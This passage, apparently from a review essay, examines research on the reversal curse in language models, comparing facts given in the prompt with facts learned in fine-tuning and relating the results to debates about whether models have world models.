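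$$(u, v) - (v, u) = (u - v,\ v - u),$$

which points in a different direction for each fact. A linear probe that looks for one common direction could miss this operation, although it would be completely regular. The probe therefore counts against the simplest kind of reverse operation, but the stronger evidence for two entries is that accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the source.

### The identity bridge

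*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* claims that next-token models can learn to reverse facts without reversed text or a change of training objective. The method adds training items that state an identity, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These items contain no information about the facts to be reversed, such as who is married to whom, but they change the weights that training produces.

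A table of four weights shows the idea. The columns stand for the name in the question, Alice or Bob, and the rows for the name in the answer:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & g \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 at the bottom left is the forward fact, from Alice to Bob. The 1s on the diagonal are the identity items, and $g$ is the reverse fact, which training never states. The paper shows that training its one-layer model tends towards weights that fit the data with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is low for matrices with a simple structure. For this table, the nuclear norm is

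$$\sqrt{3 + g^2 + 2\,|1-g|}.$$

With the identity items, the norm is about 2.24 if $g = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 if $g = 1$, so the simplest table that fits the training data also contains the reverse fact. Without them, the diagonal can be zero. The norm is then $1 + |g|$, which is smallest when $g = 0$, so the simplest table omits the reverse fact. The paper proves a corresponding result for its one-layer model with any number of couples. In an experiment with ten pairs, the network learned to reverse all of them.

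The simple version failed in a real language model. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights on 100 invented couples. With "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversed facts, and about 60 per cent of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The version that worked used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", "The name of Bob is Bob" and six repetitions of the forward fact. The model then named Bob's wife correctly about half of the time, compared with almost never after training on the forward facts alone. Results were similar for parents and children.

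The method's reverse accuracy depended on weight decay, which keeps weights small, and on the length of the names. Reverse accuracy was 12 per cent with weight decay at 0.15 and 55 per cent at 0.30. The main experiments used the setting with the highest reverse accuracy, so the figure of 50 per cent is somewhat optimistic. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when the names were one-token numbers but 10 per cent when they were three tokens long.

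### An experiment to decide between the two readings

The claim that next-token models can learn a reversal rule seems to contradict Coda-Forno and colleagues' conclusion that each direction needs its own entry, but the results are easier to reconcile. The item "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains the model to predict "Alice". The item doesn't mention Bob, but the model may infer that Alice's husband is Bob and then go from Bob to Alice. If so, training would strengthen the link from Bob to Alice, which the reversed question needs. Every couple in the test had its own identity items, so the experiment does not show that the model could reverse a marriage it had only read about in one direction.

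A decisive experiment would divide the couples into two groups and train the model on the forward facts for both, but on the identity items for only the first. If the model could then name the wives in the second group, it would have learned a rule that applies to new facts. If it could name only the wives in the first group, the identity items would have taught it the reversed facts one couple at a time.

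The experiment would need the names of the wives in the second group to appear as answers in unrelated sentences, since a model may be unable to produce a name it has never had to predict. One-token names would avoid the separate problem of long names. The model should also be asked a question such as "Who is Bob's husband?", to test whether it just names the person it associates with Bob.

The experiment should include thousands of couples. The networks that learned to reverse new facts in Wang and Sun's experiments had trained on thousands of entities, so a failure with 100 couples would not be conclusive.

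The same design would also improve on the test in which training never hid the source. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe that change as applying to the training facts in general, so the models never practised recovering a hidden source. If training instead hid the source in most facts but not in the test facts, the results would show whether a masked model can extend the skill to facts it has practised in only one direction.

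## The same facts in the prompt and in training

A model that plays chess from a PGN record has every move of the game in its prompt, while a model that cannot name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* has that fact only in its weights. If this difference explains why the two findings of September 2023 seem to conflict, a model should be able to reverse a fact in its prompt but fail to reverse the same fact after fine-tuning on it. Researchers have tested this by putting the same facts either in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data.

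### Reversal in context

In an appendix to *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues put their invented facts in the prompts of GPT-3 models. Each prompt contained three worked examples, followed by a fact in one order and a question about it in the other. Models with 1.3 to 175 billion weights answered every question correctly, and the smallest, with 350 million, scored 100 per cent in one direction and 96.67 in the other. Models of the same sizes that were fine-tuned on such facts in one order and tested in the other were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one.

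This test is very easy, because the model can answer by copying the half of the last statement that the question leaves out. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made it harder by putting the entire dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so that the model had to find the right person among all the others. They compared the probability it gave to the correct name with the probabilities of three other names, so it could not reason in writing first. Its accuracy was close to 100 per cent.

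After fine-tuning on the same facts, the model's accuracy was close to zero, although guessing would have given 25 per cent. The model always favoured names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description, so the score reflects this bias as well as the model's failure to link the description to the name.

Putting the facts in the prompt rather than in training helped less with comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspected the nonsense words were the problem. When they replaced the celebrities' names in Berglund's dataset with nonsense, accuracy with the facts in the prompt fell considerably. A general rule for reversing statements should work for any name, but the model's difficulty may have been in finding unfamiliar names in a long prompt rather than in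 reversing the statements.

The researchers also tested syllogisms. If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. It had to choose among six statements about troff and yomp. Fine-tuning raised accuracy above chance, but accuracy was much higher when the premises were in the prompt. Some of the fine-tuned model's success may have come from association, since a model that links troff with glon and glon with yomp may also link troff with yomp without following the logic.

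Fine-tuning worked better when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and generated 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning on these articles, the model reversed facts more often than chance. Other facts may have helped, because a model trained on "birds include eagles" can more easily infer that eagles are a type of bird if another text mentions that eagles have wings.

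Having the articles in the prompt still worked better overall. But it hardly helped when the only fact the articles gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to. A smaller Gemini model did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. The study tested only Gemini 1.5 models and no reasoning models, so these differences may be larger or smaller in other models.

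Lampinen and colleagues then gave a model the training text in its prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Accuracy on Berglund's reversed facts rose almost to the level reached in context. The model could therefore derive the reversed facts from the text, but fine-tuning on the text alone had not made it do so. The improvement doesn't show that the model learned to reverse new facts, because the added text could state the reversed facts directly.

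### Learning what a later task will need

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader limitation. They take the term "latent learning" from experiments with rats, which the psychologist Hugh Blodgett began in 1929. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze but still learned where to find them, although this was of no use to them at the time. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the right place.

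Suppose that a model trains on a text $x$, a question $t$ and the answer $f(x,t)$, and that the text also contains the answer to a different question $t'$. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on

$$[x,\ t,\ f(x,t)]$$

generally does not teach the model to answer $t'$ without the text, even if it has learned from other examples how to answer such questions. For the text "Plato taught Aristotle", they predict these results:

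| Question | Text in the prompt | Text seen only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

They tested this on small transformers trained from random weights, using the dataset of 1,000 entities that Coda-Forno and colleagues later adopted. One eighth of the training sequences contained a fact in both orders, so the networks could learn to reverse facts in context. The networks learned to do this and recalled the forward facts without help, but they scored close to zero on the 200 reversed facts left out of training.

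A second test used codebooks rather than reversals. The researchers made 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's assignments, others used the codebook to encode a message, and others did both. For some codebooks, certain assignments appeared in the lists but never in a message. The networks could recite these assignments. They could also encode messages with them when the list was in the prompt, but almost always failed when it wasn't.

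Storing facts in only one direction does not fully explain this failure. The network has to predict the output symbol from the input symbol in both the list and the message, so the direction is the same and only the format differs. Evidently, a network can store a fact in a way that lets it use the fact in the format it learned but not in another.

Lampinen and colleagues propose retrieval as a remedy. They put a relevant training document in the prompt, usually among irrelevant ones, both during training and in the test. The networks then did very well on reversed facts and on the codebooks. Retrieval helped less in a simulated maze, where an agent had to find objects it had often passed but never had to reach. The researchers chose the relevant documents themselves, so these experiments don't show whether a system could find them. Finding the right document should be easy for a reversed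 fact, because a search for "Aristotle" will find the sentence about Plato.

Retrieval also worked poorly when the networks had not learned to use their context. When the researchers removed the training sequences that gave a fact in both orders, networks with retrieval reversed only about 12 per cent of the held-out facts, even though the prompt contained the facts they needed. Accuracy in the corresponding codebook test was about 6 per cent. Networks therefore have to learn how to reverse facts in context, and they learn this best from documents that repeat the same information in another form. Chess records provide similar practice, since every move gives the network another chance to use the earlier moves.

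### Facts inferred from scattered documents

Models can sometimes use what they have learned in training much more flexibly than the reversal curse suggests. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each training document covered one pair of places, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown place, so no single document was enough to identify it.

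When asked directly, the fine-tuned models named the correct city 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. Random guessing among the five cities would have scored 20 per cent. The models could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. They gave the correct local food an average probability of 57 per cent, even when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

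Another task used 19 simple functions, such as $x + 14$, with random strings of letters as names. After training on inputs and outputs, the models could often define the function in Python code. They could also find the input for a given output, although their training examples always gave the input first. Treutlein and colleagues doubt that the reversal curse applies here, because the functions are simple and the models can already invert them. A model that has identified the function as $x + 14$ can find the input by subtracting 14, but no such rule leads from a film to the name of its invented director.

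The hidden cities also differ from reversed facts in where the name appears. "City 50337" is in the prompt in both training and the test, so fine-tuning can make the model respond to that name much as it does to "Paris". In a reversed question, the model has to produce the name that was in the prompt during training.

It is harder to explain in this way how the models could also state which name belonged to a given function, since the names were in the questions and fine-tuning had trained the models only on the answers. If a test question listed the possible names, a model could check each one in the direction it had learned. But if the model had to produce the name unaided, the result would conflict with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models need practice in predicting the missing name.

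Treutlein and colleagues also put the training examples in the prompt. On every task, GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. The comparison was uneven, since the prompt held at most 200 examples while fine-tuning used 5,045 for each city. However, going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt had made little difference. The models could not write out their reasoning in either case. The fine-tuned models therefore probably identified each city during training, rather than recalling the distances and working it out only when asked.

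This kind of inference was unreliable. The models failed on some functions, and they did poorly when the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. *Latent learning* discusses an earlier experiment in which models read in one document that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and in another that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When prompted as Latent's AI, they sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues say that a chain of associations could be enough to produce this result, and that success rates in such studies are usually low. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups the hidden-city result with a study in which models could describe behaviour they had learned only from examples.

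### Two-step questions

Some questions require a model to combine two facts without reversing either. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about invented people. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs, training also included a question that combined the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, to teach the models to make the connection. For another 243 pairs, the models had to connect the facts themselves.

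The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They answered the combined questions well when they could write down the spouse's name first, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The researchers could measure the probability of the correct city in two of the models, and in both it was hardly higher than that of a random city.

A transformer computes its layers in order, so it might find Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. If this were the only problem and the facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts needed for an answer would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50 per cent. Llama still failed when the researchers trained it to store the marriages in its earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones.

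Accuracy rose above chance when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. It also rose to about 20 per cent when only one of the facts came from fine-tuning. For example, Llama was fine-tuned on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The creator's name may have been in its original training. Llama could supply about 65 per cent of these second facts, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

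Balesni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but not to represent it in the form needed to look up another fact. Wang and Sun give a similar explanation for the reversal curse, that a model represents a name differently when reading it than when predicting it.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested a similar explanation with interventions. Shi changed facts about known entities, such as a person's citizenship, and then asked the model questions such as who was the head of state of that person's country. After fine-tuning, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights answered 30 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent for the original facts. At the words that referred to the country, the model's activations were no closer to those for the new country than before.

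Shi replaced these activations in a middle layer with those the original model produced when it read the new country's name. Accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose to about 55 per cent, from between 21 and 28 per cent depending on the fine-tuning method. Inserting the activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The model could therefore still perform the second step, but fine-tuning had not given it the right input.

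This suggested an addition to the training objective. If $h$ stands for the activations at a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and $e$ for the original model's activations on reading the new country's name, the extra term is

$$\frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}.$$

Keeping this term small raised accuracy from 30 to 71 per cent in Qwen2.5, and from 30 to just over 60 per cent in two other models. The training phrases closely resemble phrases in the questions, so the method partly trains the models on the first step of the test. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies that found a similar problem, in which a model retrieves the linking entity but its higher layers often do not use it.

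Shi's results also suggest that experiments using fine-tuning may underestimate how well models can use what they learned originally, because fine-tuning can damage that knowledge. After ordinary fine-tuning on a changed fact, Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 42 per cent of the questions about similar facts that it had got right before. Such damage is probably not the only cause of the reversal curse, because Grosse and colleagues found signs of the curse in models trained in the normal way.

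### How far the distinction explains the two findings

The difference between having a fact in the prompt and having it in the weights explains the results on isolated reversed facts well. It works less well as a general rule, since models identified hidden cities from their training and had trouble with nonsense names in their prompts. The codebook experiment suggests that training must also have given the model practice in using the information in the way the question requires.

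Playing chess from a game record meets both conditions. But the model also has to apply stored rules to positions it has never seen, so it must be able to use some stored knowledge flexibly.

In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions and fine-tuned models on examples of it. The models did about as well on new combinations of expressions as on combinations they had trained on. This suggests that a rule learned from many examples can transfer in a way that a single arbitrary fact does not. It doesn't mean that the models had mastered the procedure, because partly correct answers also earned credit.

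Chess games and invented biographies differ in many other ways, so a better test would use chess for both conditions. Researchers could fine-tune a model until it could recite a game called "game 417", then ask which piece stood on e4 after move 20, both with and without the moves in the prompt. If it matters whether the moves are in the prompt or were learned in training, the model should do much better with them in the prompt. It might do equally well without them there if it were allowed to write out the moves before answering.

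### Arguments from the mixed evidence

Readers who presented Slatton's report to LeCun and Marcus as a refutation were relying on the moves of a single model. Good play in new positions makes it likely that the model's activations contain a decodable board state and that the model uses it. The interventions in small Othello and chess networks make this more plausible, but they show causal use only in those networks. The games are some indirect evidence of coherence, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well against an opponent that moved at random. They do not show flexible use, since good play depended on the format of the prompt. They also provide no evidence about recall of arbitrary facts.

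Bowman's more cautious claim, that models represent the world to some extent, fits the evidence better. His further claim, that these representations let models reason without being sensitive to the precise form of the text, is too broad. The results with reversed questions, codebooks and nonsense names show that form can matter a great deal.

Marcus, by contrast, argues that reversal failures and illegal moves show that language models lack a world model. The in-context experiments weaken his appeal to Fodor and Pylyshyn's principle about reversible thoughts, because models can handle both orders when the fact is in the prompt. Reversal failures therefore count only against the fourth claim, which concerns flexible use.

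Illegal moves are more relevant to whether a model represents a chess position. They are evidence against a fully coherent board state and a flexible command of the rules, but not against a state that can be decoded or is causally used, since Karvonen's chess models had a state of that kind in both respects and still made some illegal moves. Marcus's claim that language models lack *robust* models of the world is therefore better supported than his description of them as masses of blurry memory.

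*Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* proposed that the curse affects how models look up knowledge but not how they reason. Models can reverse a fact given in the prompt, which supports this view. Results on two-step questions are harder to reconcile with it, because models that could look up both facts still failed to combine them. Shi's interventions partly answer this objection, since the second step worked once the first supplied a usable representation of the country. Models may sometimes look up a fact well enough to state it but not well enough to reason with it.

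Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the reversal curse by calling the models' knowledge patchy. The description fits their failures with stored facts well, but it too is only about how flexibly they can use those facts. A model could have patchy knowledge of celebrities and still track every piece in a game.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's notion of a local world model allows for this combination. Of these positions, it fits the mixed evidence best, but it can be hard to refute because any failure might lie outside the model's domain. To test it, researchers would have to specify the domain in advance. For a chess model, they could predict legal play from any legal PGN record and allow for failures in other notations. An illegal move after a strange but legal game would then count against the prediction. Such a boundary is much harder to draw for ordinary text.
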